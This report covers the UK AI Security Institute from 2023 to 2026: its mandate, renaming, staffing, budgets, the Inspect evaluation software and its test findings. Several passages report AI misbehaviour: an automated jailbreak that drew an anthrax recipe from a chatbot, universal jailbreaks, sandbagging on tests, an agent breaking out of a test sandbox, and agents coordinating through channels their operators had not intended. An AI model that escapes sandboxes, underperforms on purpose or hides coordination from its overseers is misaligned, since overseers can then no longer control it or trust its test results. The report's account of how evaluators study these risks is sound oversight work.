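# The UK AI Safety Institute: operations, staffing and research agenda, 2023–2025

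## What the institute is and why the UK created it

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before public release, and study how such models could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. Ministers founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce they had announced that April, and renamed it on 14 February 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

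These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model, so a company that wants to keep control of it keeps the weights private and lets outsiders do little more than send questions and read the answers.

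An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes one that the institute ran in 2026, in which models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's public release, while the company can still change the model or hold it back.

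Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The same article describes four of the institute's experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The model already had the dangerous knowledge, and the safeguard had only made it harder to reach. Alignment means making AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend, so alignment research deals with models that pursue something nobody asked for, rather than with people who want to misuse them.

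### Why ministers wanted their own testers

In early 2023 the British state had almost nobody who could judge any of this. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived that June to lead the taskforce, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Secretary of State's adviser on AI policy. Hogarth recalled this in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

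The New York Times traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) policy paper that founded the institute, set out the government's case for a public testing body. Few organisations were then evaluating the most advanced systems, and most evaluations took place inside the companies that had built them. There was no common standard of quality, and nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model shortly before launch also has a commercial reason to play down the discovery, so DSIT wanted evaluations "independent of commercial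 pressures". Sunak later told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

This is an argument about incentives. If outsiders cannot check a company's test result, they cannot tell an honest report from one shaped to suit the company. That holds even if no company has hidden or misreported a test, and DSIT did not accuse any of doing so.

DSIT also created the institute because judging whether a model's answer would really help someone build a weapon may require secret information that governments do not share with private firms. DSIT even wrote that only governments could run evaluations bearing on national security.

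The institute also suited the position of Sunak's government on regulation. It had chosen not to legislate on AI yet, holding that early or very broad rules could damage innovation, and DSIT conceded that governments would write effective rules only if they understood the technology better. An institute of technical experts let ministers learn about the risks and act on them without committing to a law.

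### From taskforce to institute

The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced the taskforce in April 2023, with an initial £100 million. It was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the industry's term for large models that can serve many purposes, and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. Besides working on safety, it was supposed to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities.

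Hogarth joined as chair in June. He had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the taskforce would test. To avoid a conflict of interest, he sold his stake after taking the post. He was still chair in May 2026.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced the institute. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, and 11 countries agreed with the leading AI companies to work together on safety evaluations. In the founding paper, DSIT turned the taskforce into a permanent body, kept Hogarth as chair and made the existing research team its core. The department kept the work on public services and national AI capability, so the new institute was responsible only for safety. DSIT also promised to fund the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end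 of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

The institute tested its first unreleased frontier model within months of being set up. The Chancellor announced the test in the early 2024 Budget. In May, the institute published its first technical results, which came from tests of models already on the market.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, replacing the government that had created the institute. It kept both the institute and its chair, though it could easily have dropped a project so closely tied to Sunak. Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, took over responsibility for the institute.

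### The mandate and its limits

The founding paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions for carrying it out.

The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems. DSIT named four areas for the early tests:

- abilities that could help a malicious person, for example in cybercrime, in chemistry and biology, or in large disinformation campaigns
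- effects on society, including psychological harm, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of safeguards and the security of the systems themselves, model weights included
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or making copies of itself that could let a system escape human oversight

The institute was also meant to do foundational research, because DSIT did not expect evaluations to be enough. A test can reveal a hazard without showing how to fix it, and testing methods were still immature. The paper gives the example of evaluators who underestimate what a system can do. DSIT wanted the institute to improve the science of evaluation, build tools that governments could use, and pursue promising work on safer systems that companies and universities had neglected.

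The institute's remaining function was to help governments, companies, researchers and the public share information voluntarily. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell one another, and DSIT thought a public body might serve as a trusted go-between. The institute also became the secretariat for an international review of the science of AI risk, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs.

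Under this mandate, the institute is not a regulator. It does not write rules or take responsibility for decisions to release a model, and it does not certify any system as safe. DSIT specified that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test, which is technically sound. If testers get a model to plan a cyberattack, they have shown that it can plan one. If they fail, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out, so the result could not support a government certificate of safety.

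The argument for withholding regulatory power from the institute is political, and later ministers have maintained it. In October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked whether the institute would gain binding functions. She answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange on its *AI Security Institute* page. In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the institute still had no legal power to make companies share their models.

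In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), drew a parallel with the factory inspectorate of 1833. It began with four inspectors, appointed because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without people to enforce them. The parallel supports the case for putting expertise inside the state, but it fits less well in that the institute, unlike the inspectorate, has no law to enforce.

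### The new name in 2025

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it to Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the institute was concerned with "serious AI risks with security implications", and named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". Other parts of DSIT would handle those questions, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a funding competition.

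The statement also announced a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home office, the interior ministry. It said the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights. In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) further justified the name by saying, without citing evidence, that it matched what the public expected of such an organisation.

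Kyle presented all of it as a clarification, saying the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That was wrong about the founding mandate, since the 2023 paper put biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the institute's first evaluation priorities. It was much more accurate about the institute's work in practice. The results the institute published in May 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but included no tests for bias. The renaming therefore brought the official remit closer to existing practice and ruled out a line of work that the founders had planned.

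The meaning of "security" changed. In 2023 DSIT had used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems against theft, sabotage and leaks, and "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from AI in general. Kyle used "security" to mean the security of the country and its citizens.

Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment, human control of AI systems and the resilience of society among its research areas, so the new name alone is a poor guide to what it studies. Some observers nevertheless feared from the start that the focus would narrow, including the Center for AI Policy in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025).

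### Where it sits and who leads it in late 2026

The institute no longer belongs to DSIT. In July 2026 the government of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and shared out its functions. Responsibility for the institute was to go to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Two days later, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), it was to go to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new structure that combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. This structure also contains a new AI Taskforce, which is separate from the institute and unconnected with the taskforce of 2023. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services.

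Henry de Zoete, who had led the work to set up the institute as Sunak's AI adviser, became its director in August 2026, when the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer and once head of safety in the original taskforce, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's Directors. The letter, dated 29 November, warned that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Jade Leung, who was chief technology officer until September, is now vice-chair.

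## Recruiting a technical team, and its size beside the AI companies

In June 2023 DSIT had one AI researcher. Hogarth wrote in his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), that the institute had recruited 23 technical researchers by 5 February 2024. He wanted 50 to 60 by the end of that year. In May the institute reported having over 30.

It is unclear whether the institute met the target. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. If the team grew evenly between the earlier count and this one, it had about 50 at the end of 2024, the bottom of Hogarth's range. But recruitment is rarely even, and both counts are minimums.

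The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees. That spring, the institute gave its total as around 250 in a job advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff. If so, about three in five people at the institute do other work, such as policy, strategy, finance and recruitment, and a fair comparison with a company's research team would exclude them.

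In the early months, Hogarth preferred to measure his team by its total years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024. The total is a crude measure, because twenty people with one year each would raise it more than one researcher with fifteen. But if all 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged about seven each, which is a lot in such a young field.

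### Getting round the hiring rules

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. Leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it.

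In 2024 the institute asked for such exemptions. DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission responded by piloting what it calls Class Approvals, which let the institute hire a small number of people for set kinds of role if it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the hires, later raised the number it allowed, and has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

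The Commission and the institute both call the pilot a success, but the Commission gave no figures for how many people the institute hired through it or how long each hire took. The first recruits, who arrived in 2023, did not come through the pilot.

In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, also credits the Class Approvals. He thinks some well-meant civil-service practices, such as hiding candidates' names from assessors and using the same standard panel for everyone, make rare technical talent harder to spot. This is plausible in a research field, where a candidate's published work is often the best evidence of ability and carries their name.

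The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, while its other staff must meet the usual civil-service nationality rules. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

Security clearance is harder. The more basic checks usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten or more. The institute's summer 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, made Developed Vetting a condition of the post. That would normally rule out a scientist whose whole career has been in California. Wallich says that long and restrictive vetting can keep such experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

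### Pay

The institute publishes its pay bands for technical staff. These come from a 2026 vacancy, the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for researchers on the control of AI agents:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
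| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The institute competes for specialists mainly through the allowance, which makes up nearly half the salary at the top of the scale. It also makes a pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary, excluding the allowance, which is worth about £21,600 a year at level 7. The allowance can raise researchers' pay above their managers'. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security and sits on the executive committee earns between £81,000 and £117,800.

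The five totals had not changed for at least a year. The institute offered the same totals in *Research Scientist*, a job advert that was circulating by May 2025.

### Why senior people came

Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, left the company in October 2023 and became the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024. She took a big pay cut when she left, Billy Perrigo wrote in a 2024 TIME profile. She told him that a body representing the public should decide how to govern AI systems, rather than the organisations that develop them.

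Geoffrey Irving was the hire Hogarth most wanted to publicise. When Hogarth and Rajkumar started recruiting in July 2023, one candidate doubted that they would hire "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was known for debate, a proposed method for aligning AI systems more capable than people. He joined as a research director in April 2024 and later became chief scientist.

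In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving wrote that he thought safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI. Every existing method still had conceptual or experimental problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of them for years. He was hopeful that the methods would work given enough time, but competition pushes companies to put speed before caution, even if most of the people in them mean well. He believed governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, and that governments would need a clear view of the risks to do it.

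He also expected to have more effect at the institute than on a company's safety team. He wrote that all of AI safety was short of people, but that the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the many people he asked for advice told him to choose the institute. He added that his argument applied only at the margin, and that it would be bad if every safety researcher made the same move.

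Irving also had moral doubts about doing safety work inside a company. It makes models safer, but in his view it also speeds up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

Irving's essay is partly an advertisement, since it ends by inviting readers to apply. It still helps explain why the pay gap did not stop him, because a higher salary at a company would not have addressed any of these reasons. The institute also gave him unusual freedom. Before joining, he asked what he would work on if others already had evaluations covered. Someone asked him what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard.

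This appeal works only on people who already think advanced AI is dangerous and that a government can do something about it, and it probably works best on those who have already earned well in industry.

Two academics, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, completed the research leadership. Gal was already a research director when Summerfield, professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined in February 2024 to lead work on AI's effects on society.

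### Departures

Some of the earliest people left quickly. Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury as a research director in October 2023, but four months later he wrote that they would find other ways to collaborate, partly so she could concentrate on other projects. David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped set up the taskforce, returned to academic work and advocacy after six months. Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

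The later changes in senior leadership matter more. By November 2026 the institute's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. Leung had divided her time between the institute and advising the Prime Minister on AI since August 2025. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

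Three of the four people who led the institute's research in May 2024 have left those posts. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was inviting interest in a research director job.

Oliver Ilott, the founding director, moved up to a senior AI post in DSIT in autumn 2025 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont replaced him and stayed about a year.

None of this gives a turnover rate for ordinary researchers, but short stays seem likely. Some staff described their time to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", and Wallich, who has since moved to a non-profit, says that rigid promotion structures cause frustration. Turnover has some benefits in a fast-changing field, since new arrivals from industry bring current knowledge. But it is a problem for the classified work, where new employees may need long vetting before they are fully useful.

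### The San Francisco office

In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco. It wanted to recruit from the Bay Area, work closely with its American counterpart, and be near companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, it planned to open the office that summer and start by hiring a research director and a team of technical staff. The institute did not say at the time how many people it would hire or for which jobs, but it promised to advertise the positions soon.

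It remains unclear whether the San Francisco office opened on time, how many people worked there, or whether it ever got its research director. All eight vacancies the institute listed in October 2026 were in London, and its careers page offered Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford and Bristol as alternatives. The biological-models post required the successful applicant to live in the UK and come to the London office at least three days a week. This suggests that San Francisco was not a main site for recruitment by late 2026, but it does not show that the office closed, since a small office could continue without advertising any jobs.

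In September 2025 the British and American governments agreed that their two institutes would exchange staff, giving them another way to serve at least one of the office's purposes.

### Budgets that overlap

More funding followed the taskforce's initial £100 million, but some of the later announcements include the same money, so adding them up would count it twice.

By mid-2026 the institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. The June 2025 spending review had allotted it £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and capital budgets for four, so the £240 million comes to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. Both are close to £66 million, so the yearly and multi-year figures probably describe much the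 same money, or the same budget in neighbouring years.

In May 2026, the New York Times put the institute's total government backing at £360 million, without saying which years the figure covered. The first £100 million and the £240 million add up to roughly that amount.

HM Treasury announced a further £120 million on 24 October 2026 in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It called the money additional, so it should come on top of the £240 million, but it did not say over how many years. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would add less than half if spread over four. The same announcement included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is a separate body.

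The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing power, through the UK's AI Research Resource and its programme for very large supercomputers. It shares these computers with other users, so the £1.5 billion is not part of its budget or the value of the computing time its researchers receive.

### How large the institute is by comparison

In its job advertisements, the institute calls itself the "world's largest and best-funded team" working to understand advanced AI risks and act on that knowledge. This is easy to believe if the comparison is only with other government teams. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put its £100 million at around ten times the budget of the US institute. That ratio is about right, but the £100 million was initial funding, not a yearly budget.

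The American body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. The newspaper converted £360 million into about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate, the UK institute's £66 million a year is $88 million, 8.8 times the American budget. Comparing the full £360 million, which covers several years, with one year of American funding would give a ratio of 48 to 1 and greatly overstate the difference.

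Even the fairer ratio is a poor measure of influence. TIME wrote that the US institute, despite having far less money, might be better placed to secure its own access to the most powerful models if necessary, because the British government has little jurisdiction over the companies that build them. The US institute's budget may also leave out work that other agencies pay for. In October 2024 the Biden administration told the institute to collaborate with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations.

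Britain also has advantages other than funding. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, reports that both Washington and Brussels respect the institute, and that the American partnership rests on Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. She is a Google policy fellow, and Google's models are among those the institute tests.

The institute looks small beside the companies, though good figures are scarce. Wallich says that for every person working to prevent catastrophic AI risk, many more are working to advance the technology, and that public safety teams are not growing as fast as private research, but he gives no figures for either. The institute's claim to be the largest team is not limited to governments, so the obvious comparison is with the companies' own safety teams. The claim is hard to check without comparable counts of their staff.

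Many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The New York Times, while most can earn no more than £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. If those packages were worth at least $2 million a year, the companies pay at least ten times as much. But company packages often include shares that employees receive over several years. A $2 million package spread over four years is $500,000 a year, about two and a half times the maximum for most institute staff.

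The institute could not close a tenfold pay gap. At $2 million each, its £66 million would pay for 44 researchers and leave nothing for other staff or expenses. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that in the United States, too, employing hundreds of specialists at private-sector pay would be too expensive and would probably break legal pay ceilings. It recommends that governments also prepare to bring in outside experts during a crisis, partly because the people with the most current knowledge mostly work in industry.

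The institute could probably afford a smaller rise. If 100 technical staff all earned the top salary of £145,000, their salaries and pensions would cost about £16.7 million a year before payroll taxes, a quarter of the institute's budget. Most earn less, so the real share is probably lower. Civil-service pay policy may therefore limit salaries more than a lack of money does.

The companies also have far more computing resources than the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, about three times the institute's annual budget. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but no public testing body could make such an offer. Irving told TIME in January 2025 that testers would need far more resources to be confident that a model lacked dangerous behaviours. He thought that, with the access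 the institute had then, some of the necessary experiments "can only be conducted at the labs".

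## Testing AI models: access agreements and the Inspect software

### What the companies agreed to

The institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. At the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to this in principle. About three weeks later, Sunak told a technology conference in London that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". TIME reported that the two sides had negotiated that wording but none of the technical details. Officials did not know whether they would get the model weights, a copy of the model on secure government computers, or a link to a model on the company's servers.

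Testers who have a model's weights can remove its refusals and see what it can then do. They can also run it on secure government computers and ask it about classified subjects. Testers who only have a link to the model can do much less, and the company can see their questions.

The government asked the companies for their models' weights, and they would not consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions protecting them from theft, and giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse others, democratic or not. Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake. They also decided to avoid antagonising the companies, since the institute depended on them for access.

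Not having access to frontier models' weights made little difference to the institute at the time, because it had neither the expertise nor the equipment to examine them. Irving told TIME that the institute would "ask again, more intensely" if it later needed them.

Some researchers feared that if a company could see the tests the institute ran over a link, it could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour in them. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies keep no logs of the tests and do not make individual testers identify themselves, while the testers enter no classified information and ask about harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects. Irving gave the example that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

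Under this compromise, the company runs the servers, so the institute largely has to trust it not to keep logs. A harmless stand-in tests general laboratory skill well, but it can miss knowledge specific to one dangerous organism. It also cannot test safeguards, since a model has no reason to refuse a harmless question. Testers with security clearance can still use what they know to choose the stand-in and judge the answer, so some of DSIT's original case for doing this work inside government still holds.

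### Question sets, experts and trials

*Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, November 2024) describes the institute's testing methods. The quickest is the automated benchmark, which tests a model on hundreds of questions and marks the answers. Testers can easily repeat it to compare many models on the same questions. But it mostly measures whether a model can produce answers that are easy to mark, while someone attempting a real attack needs help with problems that nobody wrote down in advance.

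In red-teaming, specialists in a threat work through a realistic scenario with the model. A biologist can follow up a vague answer, or notice that one wrong step would ruin the experiment. Red-teaming takes much longer than running a benchmark, and the result depends on who does it. An expert may also get far more out of a model than a novice could, in which case the results overstate the danger from novices.

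The institute also runs what it calls human uplift studies, which resemble randomised controlled trials. Participants such as novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a task, some with AI and some without, and researchers compare how well they do. This is the most direct measure of whether AI makes people more capable of harm, but the studies are slow, and the company may have released a better model by the time they finish. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to choose a safer task and argue that it resembles the dangerous one.

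A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. This could distort the results of any of these methods. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that the institute had begun experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging.

### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is the institute's software for building and running evaluations. The institute made it open source in May 2024, so anyone can use and alter it for free. Before that, teams often had to rewrite another team's test to repeat it, and small differences in how they word questions or mark answers can change a model's score. With Inspect, testers can run the same evaluation on models from different companies.

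The software's documentation divides an evaluation into parts:

- The dataset contains the questions or tasks, usually each with a target, meaning the right answer or a guide for marking.
- The solver controls how the model tackles them. A simple solver sends the question and collects the reply. Others tell the model to reason step by step, or let it work as an agent that takes many actions in a row.
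- The scorer marks the result, either by comparing it with the target or by having a second model grade it.
- Tools are functions that the model can call during a task, for example to run a program or search the web.
- Sandboxes are isolated environments in which the model's commands run, so that they cannot damage the tester's own computer.
- Logs record the messages, tool calls and scores. A tester can use them to find out whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool was broken.

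Suppose a tester wants to test a model on British geography. The dataset has 50 questions. One asks which county Ely is in, and its target is "Cambridgeshire". The solver sends each question to the model. The scorer gives 1 if the target appears in the reply and 0 if it does not. The model gets 30 right, so its accuracy is 30/50, or 0.60.

Another 50 questions would have given a somewhat different score, so the tester then has to allow for luck. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary. Here it is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40 / 50, or about 0.07. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.60, from roughly 0.46 to 0.74.

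If the 50 questions are a random sample of all the questions the tester could have asked, intervals calculated this way will contain the model's true accuracy about 95% of the time. A minister could fairly conclude that the model knows a good deal of British geography and still makes many mistakes, but not that it beats a model that got 27 right, because a gap of three questions could easily be luck. With four times as many questions, the interval would be half as wide, about 0.53 to 0.67.

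The interval accounts only for sampling error. It does not show whether the questions are a good guide to the danger that worries the minister, or whether the model would have got 45 right with a better prompt. Low scores need particular care. If the model had failed all 50 questions, the same formula would give a standard error of zero, as if the tester were certain that it could never succeed. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time, which could matter a great deal for a dangerous ability, would fail 50 independent questions in a row about once in 13 attempts.

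The sandbox's safety depends on how testers set it up. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself took serious actions that their operators had not intended. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute's testers had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access more tightly, monitoring evaluations in real time and strengthening its sandboxes. Narayan added that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would together almost certainly have prevented all of these incidents.

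### The shared library and its users

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung announced that the institute was releasing dozens of ready-made evaluations for Inspect. A university group that wants to measure a model's scientific knowledge or hacking skill can run one of these instead of writing its own, and compare its result with others'. But companies may train later models on text that includes the published questions, deliberately or not, and those models may then score well from memory. Public tests are therefore best for comparison and practice, and the institute still needs private ones.

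It has also released more specialised tools, including InspectCyber for cyber evaluations and ControlArena for experiments on keeping AI agents under control.

By the institute's first anniversary, other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that several other national institutes and independent evaluators used it, including in the United States. One of these, the American non-profit METR, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete and moved to Inspect from its own platform, Vivaria.

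Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for the whole testing industry. It would lower the cost of starting a testing firm, and British firms would benefit from being close to its developers. They add that this would take sustained government support. Inspect may be the institute's most secure achievement, since anyone can keep using the published code whatever the AI companies decide about access.

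### What the institute has found

The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year. TIME established that at least three of them, Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were tested before release. The Gemini Ultra test, which TIME was the first to report, found no significant new risks, according to two people with knowledge of it. By December 2025 the total had passed 30 models, but Beaumont did not say how many were tested before release, which would better measure how well the access agreements work.

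That month the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. It found that models in 2025 could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, compared with about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. Results that the institute published in May 2026 put the doubling time at five months since late 2024, with the most recent models well above even that trend, as Narayan told Parliament. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the older rate and about 5.3-fold at the newer one. The two estimates cover different periods, which may explain part of the difference.

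In 2025, models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In one accident in the summer of 2026, an agent used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended.

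The report was more encouraging about safeguards, which were getting harder to defeat. By late 2025 the institute had still found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But for biological misuse, finding one took testers about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The anthrax recipe its experts extracted in 2026 suggests that attackers with time and automated tools can still succeed.

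Safeguards matter less on models with public weights, because users can remove them. The institute can also test these models without anyone's permission. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight and closed models. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company's safeguards keep a dangerous cyber ability from criminals, they may therefore do so for only about half a year.

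### Secrecy and influence

TIME's main criticism in January 2025 was that the institute had not yet shown that its tests made AI systems safer. The institute often did not publish its results or reveal whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Ilott and Leung likewise wrote that the results often contain sensitive material.

This is a good reason to withhold the details of a biological test or a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason not to say whether a company fixed the problem, since the institute could often report a fix without describing the flaw. Parliament has also had some trouble getting answers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

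The evidence of the institute's influence is better now than when TIME wrote. Beaumont reported that the institute's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and that its work with developers had led to fixes. The institute has an interest in presenting its work this way, but Anthropic also wrote in September 2025 that one of the jailbreaks had led it to restructure its safeguards. Companies have their own reasons to want such fixes, so it would be much stronger evidence if a company delayed a profitable release because of an institute finding. Beaumont's review of the year includes no such case.

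The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a broader criticism in *Under the radar?* (2024). After interviewing experts in companies, universities and civil society, it concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish that a model is safe, partly because developers can game them and partly because laboratory results may not carry over to real use. Irving largely agreed, telling TIME that the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". Ilott and Leung valued the tests as evidence governments could use to decide whether to intervene, while the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted them to be part of a wider system of regulation.

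### Access without a law

The companies can withdraw their cooperation with the institute, and another government can interrupt it, as happened in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said that the companies were American and that the aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model.

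The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The companies could then share their models with the institute but did not have to. Later that month, in the PoliticsHome article *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress, but asked whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

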